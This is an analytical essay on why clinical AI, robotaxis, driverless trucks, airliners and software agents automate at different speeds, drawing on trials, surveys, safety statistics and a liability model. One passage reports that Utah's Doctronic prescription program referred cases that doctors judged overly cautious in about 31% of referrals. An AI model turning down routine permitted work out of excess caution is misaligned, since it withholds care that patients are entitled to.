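Note-taking programs listen to a patient's visit and draft the notes, which the doctor corrects and signs. At the Permanente Medical Group in California, 7,260 doctors used one in about 2.5 million visits over 63 weeks ending in December 2024. The benefits can be modest. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (Lukac et al., 2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors to one of two programs or to their usual way of working. One program cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual practice, while the other had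 no clear effect. Doctors also reported occasional errors that mattered clinically.

Nobody required AI programs that write clinical notes to make several times fewer mistakes than doctors make in their own notes. Doctors wanted relief from paperwork, and hospitals could buy the software without waiting for insurers to cover it.

Decision-support software can spread even when it is inaccurate. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested a program that hundreds of US hospitals were using to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients. Epic, the medical records company that made it, has since revised it. Hospitals could adopt the program easily because it came with their existing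 records software and because a doctor decided what to do about each alert.

Image triage programs check scans for urgent conditions and move the ones they flag up the radiologist's queue. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes a cleared program that checks a single CT scan for 14 conditions. If the program misses one, a radiologist still reads the scan, but later than if the program had flagged it. In a 2024 survey of 572 members of the European Society of Radiology, 48% said they used AI, up from 20% in 2018, although radiologists interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

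### Replacing one of two readers

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to this standard screening or to screening in which an AI program scored each scan for risk. According to Lund University, at least one radiologist still read every scan in the AI group, and the score determined whether a second did too. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

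*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026), published in January, reports the final results, which cover two years of follow-up. The most important measure was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these are cancers that the readers missed at screening.

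| Result | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI arrangement also reduced the number of readings by 44%, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

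According to a press summary published by ecancer, AI reduced diagnoses in the following years by 12%. The rates reported by HealthDay (2026) correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 women could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from those counts gives a range from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. That range is good enough to show non-inferiority, which the trial was designed to test. Researchers would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

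Screening with AI also found 76 more cancers but prevented only about 11 interval cancers, if any. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been diagnosed within two years. Finding them early may have saved lives, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm.

If interval cancers are counted as the harm, the AI arrangement has a safety multiple of only about 1.1, compared with 5.6 for injury crashes involving Waymo's cars. A health service that demanded a multiple of 5 would have to reject the arrangement, even though it saves reading time in a specialty short of staff.

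*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) reports the results of PRAIM, a German study of 463,094 women in everyday screening. Two radiologists still read each scan, but they could use a program that labeled some scans as normal and warned them when they were about to dismiss one it rated as suspicious. Radiologists who used the program found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and did not call back more women for further tests. However, they chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

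Blake reports that Vara, the company whose software PRAIM tested, received European certification in September 2026 for a program that can report normal mammograms in 32 countries without a radiologist reviewing them.

### Eye screening and normal X-rays

In 2018 the FDA authorized the first AI program to screen for diabetic eye disease on its own, after it met the fixed accuracy targets described earlier. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the program, now called LumineticsCore, decides whether the patient needs to see an eye doctor. This screening has had its own billing code since 2021. In the claims study, it was one of the two most billed uses of AI, with more than 10,000 claims, but that is a small number in a country where about 38 million people have diabetes.

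The FDA never demanded superhuman safety, so such a demand from the agency doesn't explain this. Liability isn't an obvious obstacle either, since the maker accepts responsibility for the program's errors and insures against them.

The economics look like a bigger problem. Suppose a clinic spends $15,000 on a camera and keeps $20 from each exam after paying for the software. It would need 750 exams to recover the cost. A family doctor with 2,000 patients, 200 of whom have diabetes, would need almost four years to do that many, even if all 200 had an exam every year. Staff also have to take the photographs, enter the results in patients' records and arrange referrals. An eye clinic already has the equipment, but it has less need for the software because it has a doctor who can examine the patient.

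The program can be very useful in clinics that install it. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf et al., 2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI exam at their clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Everyone in the first group completed an exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second. Yet the claims study found that medical AI in general was much more common in richer, metropolitan areas with academic medical centers, where patients probably need it least. Claims data can't show why other clinics didn't buy a program, so distrust may also have played a part.

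A developer of chest X-ray AI can meet a stricter threshold by letting the program handle fewer cases. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (Plesner et al., 2024) tested this on X-rays from 1,961 patients in Denmark.

| Abnormal X-rays the program had to catch | Normal X-rays it could clear alone |
|---|---|
| 98% | 52.7% |
| 99% | 47.1% |
| 99.9% | 24.5% |

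Reducing the share of missed abnormalities from 2% to 0.1% roughly halved the number of normal X-rays the program could clear. Radiologists would read the rest. A robotaxi company can also avoid difficult conditions, as Waymo did by leaving the freeways, but a car must still deal with whatever happens during a trip.

Since 2022, Europe has allowed a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit to report normal chest X-rays by itself. In June 2026, the US FDA gave "breakthrough" status to a program that drafts chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). That status can speed up the FDA's review, but it doesn't authorize the company to sell the program.

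### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI program from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. The pilot started with 192 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). Patients verify their identity, photograph the pill bottle or label, and answer questions about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. The program checks a pharmacy database, then renews the prescription or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

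The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how the Utah pilot would become autonomous in stages. Doctors review the first 250 patients' prescription renewals before they reach a pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' afterward. After that, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The stated aim is equivalence with ordinary care, so the agreement doesn't demand superhuman safety.

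Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the results of the first five months. The program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It referred the other 28% to a doctor, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious. As shares of all requests, these figures work out as follows:

| Program's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
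|---|---|---|
| Renew | 66% | 6% |
| Refer to a doctor | 19% | 9% |

When the first doctor wanted more information before renewing, a second doctor reviewed the case. At least one of the two supported renewal in 97% of cases. This measure is lenient because cases where the first doctor agreed with the program got no second review, so a second opinion could only raise the rate. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent review.

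Utah set a standard for a similar pilot by Legion Health, whose program renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the program must agree with doctors on more than 98% of its first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's program would fail the first test at either 91% or 97% agreement.

A doctor might also fail Legion's standard, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 cases. Utah's *Healthcare AI* slides report that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's program about as often as they agreed with each other. If two doctors agree 91% of the time, they would disagree in about 22 of 250 cases. A rule that appears to require only agreement with doctors can therefore be stricter than the standard doctors themselves meet. Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* also asks companies to compare disagreements between the program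 and doctors with disagreements among doctors, which is a fairer test.

Neither measure is much help in estimating rare harm. Disagreements matter little if the cases carry no risk, and Utah's early reports rated the risk in Doctronic's cases no higher than "minor-to-moderate". But by the rule of three, if 250 renewals caused no serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. With 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24%, or 1 in 417.

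Seven months after the launch, doctors were still approving every renewal. Utah later extended the first phase from 250 prescriptions in total to 250 for each group of drugs, according to the state's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The published drug list has at least nine classes. If the groups match those classes, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before the program can renew all its drugs on its own.

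Doctors' objections may have contributed to this caution. In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only afterward and called for the pilot's suspension. The state replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal and later set up a working group with the board. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

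Doctors may also want to protect their work, but many see prescription renewals as an administrative burden and would lose less income if AI handled them than taxi drivers would lose to robotaxis. Doctors may have more to lose in the long run. Doctronic's co-founder hopes that AI will let each doctor manage thousands more patients, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

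Liability and software integration have also shaped the pilot. Every prescription goes out under a licensed doctor's name, even if the doctor never saw the request, and companies must either carry insurance that covers AI errors or self-insure. In Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026), the health law professor Michelle Mello says courts haven't yet worked out who is responsible for such errors. Doctronic could start without connecting to hospital records because it had the pharmacy database, but Utah has since tightened its requirements on access to patient records.

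Utah is nevertheless expanding the program. New pilots cover acne care and postpartum physical therapy (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Unlike renewals, these involve assessing a patient and choosing a treatment. The state says it requires more evidence when a wrong answer would do more harm, and its pilots exclude emergencies and unstable patients.

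Federal permission is a separate problem. Doctronic's executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought approval from the FDA, which oversees software that directly affects medical decisions. In August 2026, the FDA asked for public comments on how to evaluate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026), so the federal standard for programs like Doctronic's is still unsettled.

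### What patients and doctors say about AI acting alone

Patients often like the idea of AI in medicine but want a doctor in charge. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch et al., 2025) surveyed 13,806 patients in 43 countries. About 58% had a positive view of AI in health care, but 73% preferred decisions led by a doctor, even if those decisions were slightly less accurate. This fits the Australian breast screening survey described earlier, in which many respondents opposed AI working alone however accurate it was. The international survey took place in 2023, though, before many patients had much experience with AI.

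Patients' behavior in Utah suggests the opposite, since Doctronic says many return to renew a second or third prescription. But those patients chose to use an AI service, and a doctor was still checking the result. Patients in the pilot can ask for a doctor at any point, and the company must report how often they do in the second phase. That rate should be better evidence of what patients want than a survey, at least for patients willing to try the service.

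Doctors seem most enthusiastic about AI that leaves clinical decisions to them. In an American Medical Association survey of 1,183 physicians, published in February 2025, 57% said reducing administrative work was the biggest opportunity for AI, and 47% chose more oversight as the regulatory change that would most increase their trust in AI. Eric Bressman, a doctor at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Associated Press that AI prescribing programs should face rigorous standards like those for human doctors, though he doesn't oppose AI prescribing. Lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have proposed formal licenses for AI medical services.

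### Why clinical AI follows a different curve

Clinical AI has spread quickly as an assistant and hardly at all as a replacement for doctors. Several differences between medicine and driving should have produced the opposite result. A patient chooses to use Doctronic, but a pedestrian doesn't choose to be near a robotaxi, so people should be more willing to let a program like Doctronic act alone. Medical errors also mostly harm the patient, so a hospital's neighbors have little reason to protest. But patients don't always choose. For example, a woman who goes for breast screening may have no say in how a program reads her scan.

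Trials cost less for medical AI than for self-driving vehicles, but most developers of medical AI haven't run one, so cheaper testing can't explain much about how their products spread.

The best explanation for the difference between the two curves is that keeping a human in charge costs less in medicine than in driving. A safety driver has to stay in the car for the whole trip, but a radiologist can often read a normal mammogram in less than a minute. In MASAI, using AI reduced the number of readings by 44% while keeping at least one human reader for each mammogram. Keeping a doctor also makes it easier to get paid and to assign responsibility for mistakes. A medical AI company therefore has much less to gain than Waymo from proving its product can work alone.

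Many supervised programs also have few users because of how they are paid for. A robotaxi passenger pays for the ride directly, while a hospital may have to buy an AI program without being able to bill anyone for it. Note-taking software largely avoids this problem because doctors want it for themselves.

Vara's new program will test how much a staff shortage affects the decision to let AI clear normal mammograms alone. Where two radiologists normally read each scan, this would save both readings, while keeping one radiologist would save only one. But European certification doesn't require screening programs to let the software clear scans alone, and German screening rules still require two doctors to read every scan.

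## Which sectors automate first

The cost of supervision explains much of the difference between medicine and driving, but a more general rule might predict when each kind of work becomes autonomous. A sector first waits for its machines to reach the safety multiple that people require, and then for someone to prove that they have reached it:

W = ln(M ÷ m) ÷ r + 3M ÷ (H × V)

The first term is the delay formula, where M is the required multiple, m is the machine's multiple today and r is the learning rate. The second term applies the rule of three, where H is the human rate of harm per mile or task and V is the number of miles or tasks the machines complete each year. This term is a minimum because it assumes a record with no harm. A company can shorten the total by collecting evidence while its machines are still improving, if the regulator accepts miles driven by older software.

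### What shortens the wait

The required safety multiple over human performance is lower where errors are reversible, because someone who can undo a mistake has less reason to demand that a machine make fewer mistakes than a person. It is also lower at closed sites, which keep out bystanders who never agreed to the risk. Machines at these sites also avoid many of the situations they handle worst.

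Quick feedback speeds up learning. A programmer can find out within minutes that new code fails a test, while a radiologist may not learn about a missed cancer for two years. A high volume of work provides more mistakes to learn from and reduces the time needed to show that a system is safer than people.

A weak human baseline makes demands for superhuman safety easier to meet, because it raises the machine's safety relative to humans and makes the difference easier to show. In 2020, US regulators certified a system that lands a small plane by itself when a passenger presses a button. It is meant for flights on which the only pilot has collapsed, so the human alternative is a passenger who can't fly.

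Safety demands affect which sectors automate first only once machines can roughly do the work. Mining companies were running driverless trucks in 2008, long before useful software agents existed, so this order isn't evidence that people demanded more safety from software.

In the table below, the figure for software agents comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, and the trucking figure comes from Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work*. The mining figure is a conservative total for the two largest manufacturers, Caterpillar and Komatsu.

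| Work | What shortens the wait | What lengthens it | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software agents | Reversible errors, fast feedback, high volume | A few actions that nobody can undo | Claude Code users average 20 hours a week (2026) |
| Mines and warehouses | Closed sites, repeated routes | Heavy machines near workers | Over 1,000 driverless mine trucks and a million Amazon warehouse robots (2025) |
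| Robotaxis | High mileage, low speeds | Bystanders, rare deaths | About 4,000 Waymo cars (autumn 2026) |
| Driverless trucks | Repeated routes | Bystanders, heavy vehicles, high speeds | 25 Aurora trucks (July 2026) |
| Radiology | Frequent errors, archives of old scans | Slow feedback, serious harm from missed disease | Used by 48% of surveyed European radiologists, mostly under supervision (2024) |
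| Airliner cockpits | Detailed flight records | A very strong human baseline, hundreds of people aboard | No large airliners in service with one pilot |

These figures measure different things, so they show only roughly how far each sector has automated. Many of Amazon's robots only carry shelves in areas closed to people, which is much easier than driving a taxi.

### What software agents are trusted to do

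Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed 998,481 tool calls made by agents that customers had built on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

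Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. This fits the rule, since agents have spread furthest in work where people can undo most mistakes. But 0.8% of a million actions is about 8,000. An agent that took 100 actions to finish a job would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action if these were spread evenly, though they probably cluster in certain jobs, such as writing to customers.

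Claude also rated each action from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Checking whether computer systems were running normally scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Exceptions included cryptocurrency trading, which scored 7.7 for autonomy, although Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades were real.

Users seem to relax their safety thresholds as they gain experience. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people who had reached 750. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They had apparently switched from approving every step to watching for trouble. Some of the change may come from cautious users quitting, and some from people taking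 time to change the default setting.

People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. This result fits the rule less well, because people who supervised in proportion to what could go wrong would probably be more involved in the complex tasks. Approving every step of a long task is tedious, so the effort of supervision may matter as much as the risk.

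The data come from one company, and Claude classified them. Counting single actions exaggerates software engineering's share, because a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times. Customers may also check the results later in ways that Anthropic can't see.

### Wages, digital access and cost

More than 60% of computing and publishing firms use AI, compared with a quarter of all US businesses, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in December 2026. The ordering rule predicts this, because an editor or programmer can usually correct a mistake before it hurts anyone. But so does the simpler theory that companies first automate work that is highly paid, already done on a computer and cheap to automate. Programmers are expensive, and a software agent needs no new equipment to do their work.

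To separate the two explanations, we need work that is well paid and easy to automate but dangerous, or work that is poorly paid but harmless. Trucks and taxis offer one such comparison. *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) points out that truck driving pays well and too few people want to do it. The task also looks simple, since it is mostly highway driving along a known route. Taxi drivers usually earn less and must handle city streets. If wages decided the order, trucks should have been automated before taxis.

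Driverless trucks have a further commercial advantage because they don't have to stop for a driver to rest. US law limits truck drivers to 11 hours at the wheel before a long rest. The *4Q25 Shareholder Letter* from Aurora, a self-driving truck company, describes a route of more than 1,000 miles from Fort Worth to Phoenix that one driver couldn't legally cover without stopping. Yet Waymo opened its driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, while Aurora didn't start carrying freight without a driver until May 2025. By July 2026, Aurora had 10 driverless routes across the southern United States (Aurora, 2026).

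A loaded truck can weigh 20 times as much as a car and takes longer to stop, so people have reason to hold it to a higher safety standard. The longer stopping distance also makes the engineering harder, because the truck must detect hazards from farther away. Self-driving taxis may have come first partly because they were easier to build. Paxton calls the industry of the early 2020s a "graveyard of failed startups", which suggests that many companies ran out of money before they had a truck whose safety was worth testing.

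Proving safety is also slow with so few trucks. By June 2026, Aurora's driverless trucks had covered 440,000 miles, about a ninth of the 3.9 million injury-free miles needed to show that they injure people no more often than ordinary drivers do. If Aurora reaches its target of a couple of hundred trucks by the end of the year and each drives 150,000 miles annually, the fleet could cover 3.9 million miles in about seven weeks. Showing the same for deaths requires 275 million miles, which would still take nine years. Testing can even reduce deployment. In early 2026, Aurora cut its driverless fleet, which had reached 10 trucks in December, partly to free capacity for checking new routes.

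### The same software on two kinds of road

Kodiak, another self-driving truck company, allows a cleaner comparison because it uses one AI system for all its trucks but prepares a separate safety case for each environment, according to Kodiak (2026). Since December 2024, its driverless trucks have carried sand for fracking in the Permian Basin, an oil-producing region of Texas and New Mexico. MarketBeat's *Kodiak AI CEO* describes these as private-road deployments. By the end of September 2026, 37 trucks had worked about 58,000 paid hours with nobody in the cab, according to CFi.CN's *Kodiak安全报告更新 2026推IKEA无人高速货运* (2026).

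In September, Kodiak's trucks still carried a safety observer on the highway between Dallas and Houston, though the company said the observer no longer needed to take control (Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak Targets Dallas–Houston for Driverless Trucks* (2026)). Kodiak planned to remove the observer by the end of 2026, two years after it removed drivers from its oilfield trucks.

High wages can't easily explain this difference. Long-distance freight is a much larger market than fracking sand, and major trucking companies already pay Kodiak to haul freight with safety drivers on board. Cost may have mattered somewhat, because private roads allow heavier loads and drivers are hard to find for remote oilfields. But Kodiak had willing customers in both places, and the main difference on the highway was the presence of other people traveling at high speed.

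Kodiak tracks how much of its highway safety case is complete, and that share rose from 84% in February to 93% in August and 99% in October. The share measures finished paperwork and testing, not how safely the trucks drive, and the company hasn't said how many times safer than human drivers they must be.

The oilfield trucks also started work without anything close to statistical proof of safety. Even if they have never hurt anyone, their 58,000 hours are about 0.2% of what it would take to prove that they meet the EU's indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours. Closed sites therefore seem to shorten the wait mostly because people ask for less proof there. Kodiak's *Best of 2025* reports that data from the oilfield have also sped up the company's highway work, so starting on a closed site can help a company through the deployment trap.

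Politics can also delay automation in ways that neither explanation covers. California barred heavy driverless trucks from its public roads until new rules in April 2026, whatever their safety record. The state issued its first permits to test them to Aurora and Kodiak that August, days after the Teamsters union sued to repeal the rules (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

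### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airliner cockpits are the hardest case for the theory that wages and digital access decide which sectors automate first. Airline pilots are highly paid, autopilots already do most of the flying, and a British airliner landed automatically with paying passengers in 1965. On that theory, cockpits should have been among the first to automate, yet every large airliner still carries at least two pilots.

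From 2021, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) studied two ways of using fewer pilots: leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rested, and having only one pilot for the whole flight. It required both to be as safe as today's two-pilot operations, but not several times safer.

With current cockpits, even equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", according to the passage from the study quoted in AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). AFM.aero's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) explains that the researchers were concerned about a lone pilot falling ill, getting tired or dozing off, and about the loss of cross-checking between pilots. That headline goes too far, because the agency called for more research and new technology, and "smart cockpits" that could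 monitor the pilot remain a possibility.

FLYER reports that a consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Center carried out the work. EASA's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* carries a disclaimer that it expresses the contractor's opinion. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, welcomed the finding. It has an obvious interest in keeping two pilots, but that doesn't weaken the concerns about illness and fatigue.

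The safety requirement delays automation in aviation mainly because it is hard to prove that a system meets it. The airline trade body IATA counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or one in 5.8 million. Showing from flight records alone that a new system is as safe would take about 17 million flights without a fatal accident. A trial fleet of 100 aircraft making five flights a day each would need 95 years. Regulators also use other evidence, and can test in a simulator how well one pilot copes with an engine failure. But the calculation shows why it can be harder to prove that a new system is as safe as current flights than to prove that a car is five times as safe as human drivers on city streets.

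Labor cost per passenger could also explain why airliners still have pilots. Suppose a pilot costs an airline $300 an hour and the plane carries 150 passengers. Removing that pilot saves $2 per passenger for each hour of flight, while removing a taxi driver can save most of the fare. The airline's savings may be too small to justify confronting the regulator, the unions and nervous passengers.

### Cases the rule doesn't explain

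The rule doesn't explain well why some harmless work still isn't automated. Folding laundry involves few bystanders and its errors are easy to fix, but people still fold nearly all of it by hand because capable robots are expensive and slow. Much office work is also low-risk, yet customer service and sales each account for only a few percent of the agent actions in Anthropic's data. Cost also seems to have held back autonomous eye screening more than safety concerns have.

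Safety thresholds affect the order mainly among jobs that machines can already do and that someone would pay to automate. Even among those jobs, a rule that predicts the order from factors such as error frequency and feedback speed is easy to fit after the fact, because nobody has agreed how much each factor should count. In radiology, for example, frequent errors make it faster to prove that a system is safe enough, but slow feedback delays learning, so almost any outcome could seem to confirm the rule.

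Predictions about future deployments would test the rule more fairly. If the rule is right, cargo planes should fly with one fewer pilot before passenger planes do, and driverless trucks should reach ports and quarries before busy highways in each new country. Wages and equipment are similar within each pair, so the reverse order would be strong evidence against the rule.

### Selling a supervised version first

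A company whose product does not yet meet the threshold for autonomy can sell a supervised version. Tesla's customers watch the road themselves, while Kodiak's highway freight service comes with safety drivers.

A business partner can also insist on a person in the vehicle. Aurora put an observer in the front seat less than three weeks after its driverless launch in May 2025 because a partner was concerned about prototype parts in the truck, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Earns First Revenue in a Quarter of Milestones*. Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, said the software was still responsible for all the driving. The company planned to run trucks without an observer from the second quarter of 2026, so an objection about parts may have kept a person in the cab for about a year.

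Whether a supervised system is safer than a person working alone depends on how many of the system's mistakes the supervisor catches. Suppose human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, and an assistance system would crash once every 5,000 miles if nobody intervened. The driver must catch 99% of its mistakes to match ordinary driving. If the system becomes ten times better, catching 90% is enough. But the driver now sees a dangerous mistake only once every 50,000 miles, or nearly four years of average driving, and may have stopped paying attention by then. A better system can therefore be more dangerous until it is good enough to need little help.

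### What happens when people supervise machines

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 and found little evidence that partial automation (Level 2) prevents crashes. Automatic emergency braking, by contrast, cuts front-to-rear crashes by about half. Emergency braking steps in when a human driver makes a mistake, whereas partial automation does the driving and leaves the person the duller job of watching for its mistakes.

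In April 2024, US safety regulators closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot after identifying at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system appeared to play a part. That count doesn't give a crash rate. Tesla reports one crash every 6.36 million miles on Autopilot in the third quarter of 2025, compared with one every 702,000 miles for US drivers in general. This ninefold difference is weak evidence of how much safer the same drivers would be with Autopilot on the same roads, because people use Autopilot mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer per mile, and Tesla counts mainly crashes severe enough to set off airbags or other restraints.

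Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good machine. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 doctors on difficult written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, and those with only their usual resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so many of the doctors who had it apparently didn't use a better answer that was available to them. The result may not carry over to a clinic, because the researchers wrote GPT-4's instructions carefully and the cases came with the relevant facts already collected.

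Other supervisors trust the machine too much to provide much protection against its mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms with advice they believed came from an AI program. The least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80% when the advice was correct to about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

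Supervisors may also lose the skills they need. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to spot precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found a growth fell from 28% before the centers adopted it to 22% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so other changes at the centers could explain some of the drop.

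Even so, human supervision is usually the safer choice early in a technology's life, when the AI performs worse than people. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, but better than people alone, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination tended to outperform both.

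Human supervision is especially valuable against a fault that every copy of a machine shares. Even a driver who was usually worse than the software might have stopped the Cruise car before it dragged a pedestrian.

Aviation shows how well supervision can work. Pilots spend much of a flight watching an autopilot, and airline travel is extremely safe. But airlines select and train those pilots, test them repeatedly in simulators and put two in the cockpit. At cruising altitude, pilots often have minutes to deal with a problem. A commuter in a partly automated car may have two seconds and has had no special training. Companies that sell supervised systems can copy some of aviation's safeguards by monitoring drivers' attention, or by occasionally showing radiologists scans with known answers.

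### When the most harmful work waits longest

Automation should come earlier where the human baseline is weak, but some of the work in which people do the most harm could still be automated late. Proving that a system is safer than people depends on the rate of harm per task, while total harm also depends on how often people do the task.

Suppose there are two jobs. In the first, people make a minor, reversible mistake in one task out of 100, and customers will accept a machine that does no worse. In the second, people kill someone in one task out of a million, and the public demands a machine five times as safe. A company that can run a million trial tasks a year could prove its machine in the first job after 300 tasks without a mistake, which would take less than three hours. In the second, it would need 15 million tasks without a death, which would take 15 years. Proof takes longer in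 the second job because fatal mistakes are rarer and because they lead the public to demand a machine safer than people.

Road freight resembles the second job. Crashes involving large trucks kill more than 5,000 people a year in the United States, although other drivers cause many of these crashes. Yet Aurora, a self-driving truck company, had only 25 trucks. Airliners are also being automated late, but US airlines have had no fatal crashes in most recent years, so keeping two pilots leads to few avoidable deaths, if any. Late automation is perverse only where people cause a lot of harm that machines would prevent.

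A regulator can reduce the problem by judging machines on a more common harm, such as injuries, which takes far fewer miles to measure. This works only if a machine that causes fewer injuries also causes fewer deaths. A truck that rarely scrapes another vehicle but sometimes fails to see a stopped car at 65 miles per hour would have a low injury rate but a high death rate.

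## What the threshold does to developers' spending on safety

A company that must make its trucks or taxis safer than human drivers before they can operate commercially has to pay for that safety first, hoping to earn the money back later. A stricter threshold leads it to spend more if expected profits still cover the cost, and nothing if they don't. Liability for crashes affects the same calculation, so economists usually study liability and safety thresholds together.

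### One carmaker and its stock of safety

Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, modeled a single company that is developing a self-driving car for the US market. (The *Journal of Economic Dynamics and Control* published the article in 2022.) The company chooses how much to invest in safety at each moment, when to launch and what to charge. Its investment builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S, which loses 7% of its value a year. The car's accident rate per year is

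α(S) = 0.12 ÷ (0.05 + S)

Insurance claims suggest that ordinary cars have about 7.4 accidents a year per 100 cars, a rate the self-driving car matches when S reaches 1.57. Early investment prevents the most accidents. Raising S from 1 to 2 prevents 5.6 accidents a year per 100 cars, while raising it from 3 to 4 prevents only one. Doubling the rate of investment from 0.5 to 1 nearly triples the cost.

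Buyers know how safe a self-driving car is and take that into account. An average accident does $39,200 of damage, but car owners act as if they will bear only about $22,000 of it, because insurance or bankruptcy would protect them from the rest. The keenest buyers value a self-driving car at $1,000 a year more than an ordinary one, so they would accept about 4.5 extra accidents a year per 100 cars (0.045 × $22,000 ≈ $1,000). A company that faced no liability would launch as soon as its cars got down to 12 accidents a year per 100 cars, which is 62% more than ordinary cars have.

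### How liability changes the company's plans

Dawid and Muehlheusser first model a form of strict liability in which the company pays a fixed share of the damage from every accident its cars cause, however careful it has been. A larger share eventually makes the cars safer, because each accident prevented saves the company more money. The improvement is small, though. Solving the model with its own numbers gives a long-run rate of about 3.5 accidents per 100 cars when the company pays nothing and 3.3 when it pays 29% of the damage.

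In the early years, liability has the opposite effect. It raises the cost of each car, which delays the launch and reduces sales, and a company that expects low sales in the near term has less reason to make its cars safer now. For about the first eight years, the company with no liability has the safest technology. The company with a 29% share of liability launches after 7.3 years and takes about 20 years to overtake it on safety. At any higher share, the company expects to lose money and never starts.

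Liability is so harmful here partly because owners of ordinary cars also avoid part of the cost of accidents, and the manufacturers of those cars pay none of it in the model. If the maker of self-driving cars had to pay for all the damage they caused, it could sell them profitably only once they were about 10% safer than ordinary cars. Dawid and Muehlheusser conclude that under strict liability, makers of self-driving cars should bear no more liability than other carmakers do.

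### What a minimum standard does instead

Under a negligence standard, the company pays for all the damage if its cars fall short of a set level of safety, and for none if they meet it. This gives the company a reason to reach the standard quickly, so its investment keeps rising until the cars meet it, then drops to roughly what it would have been without liability.

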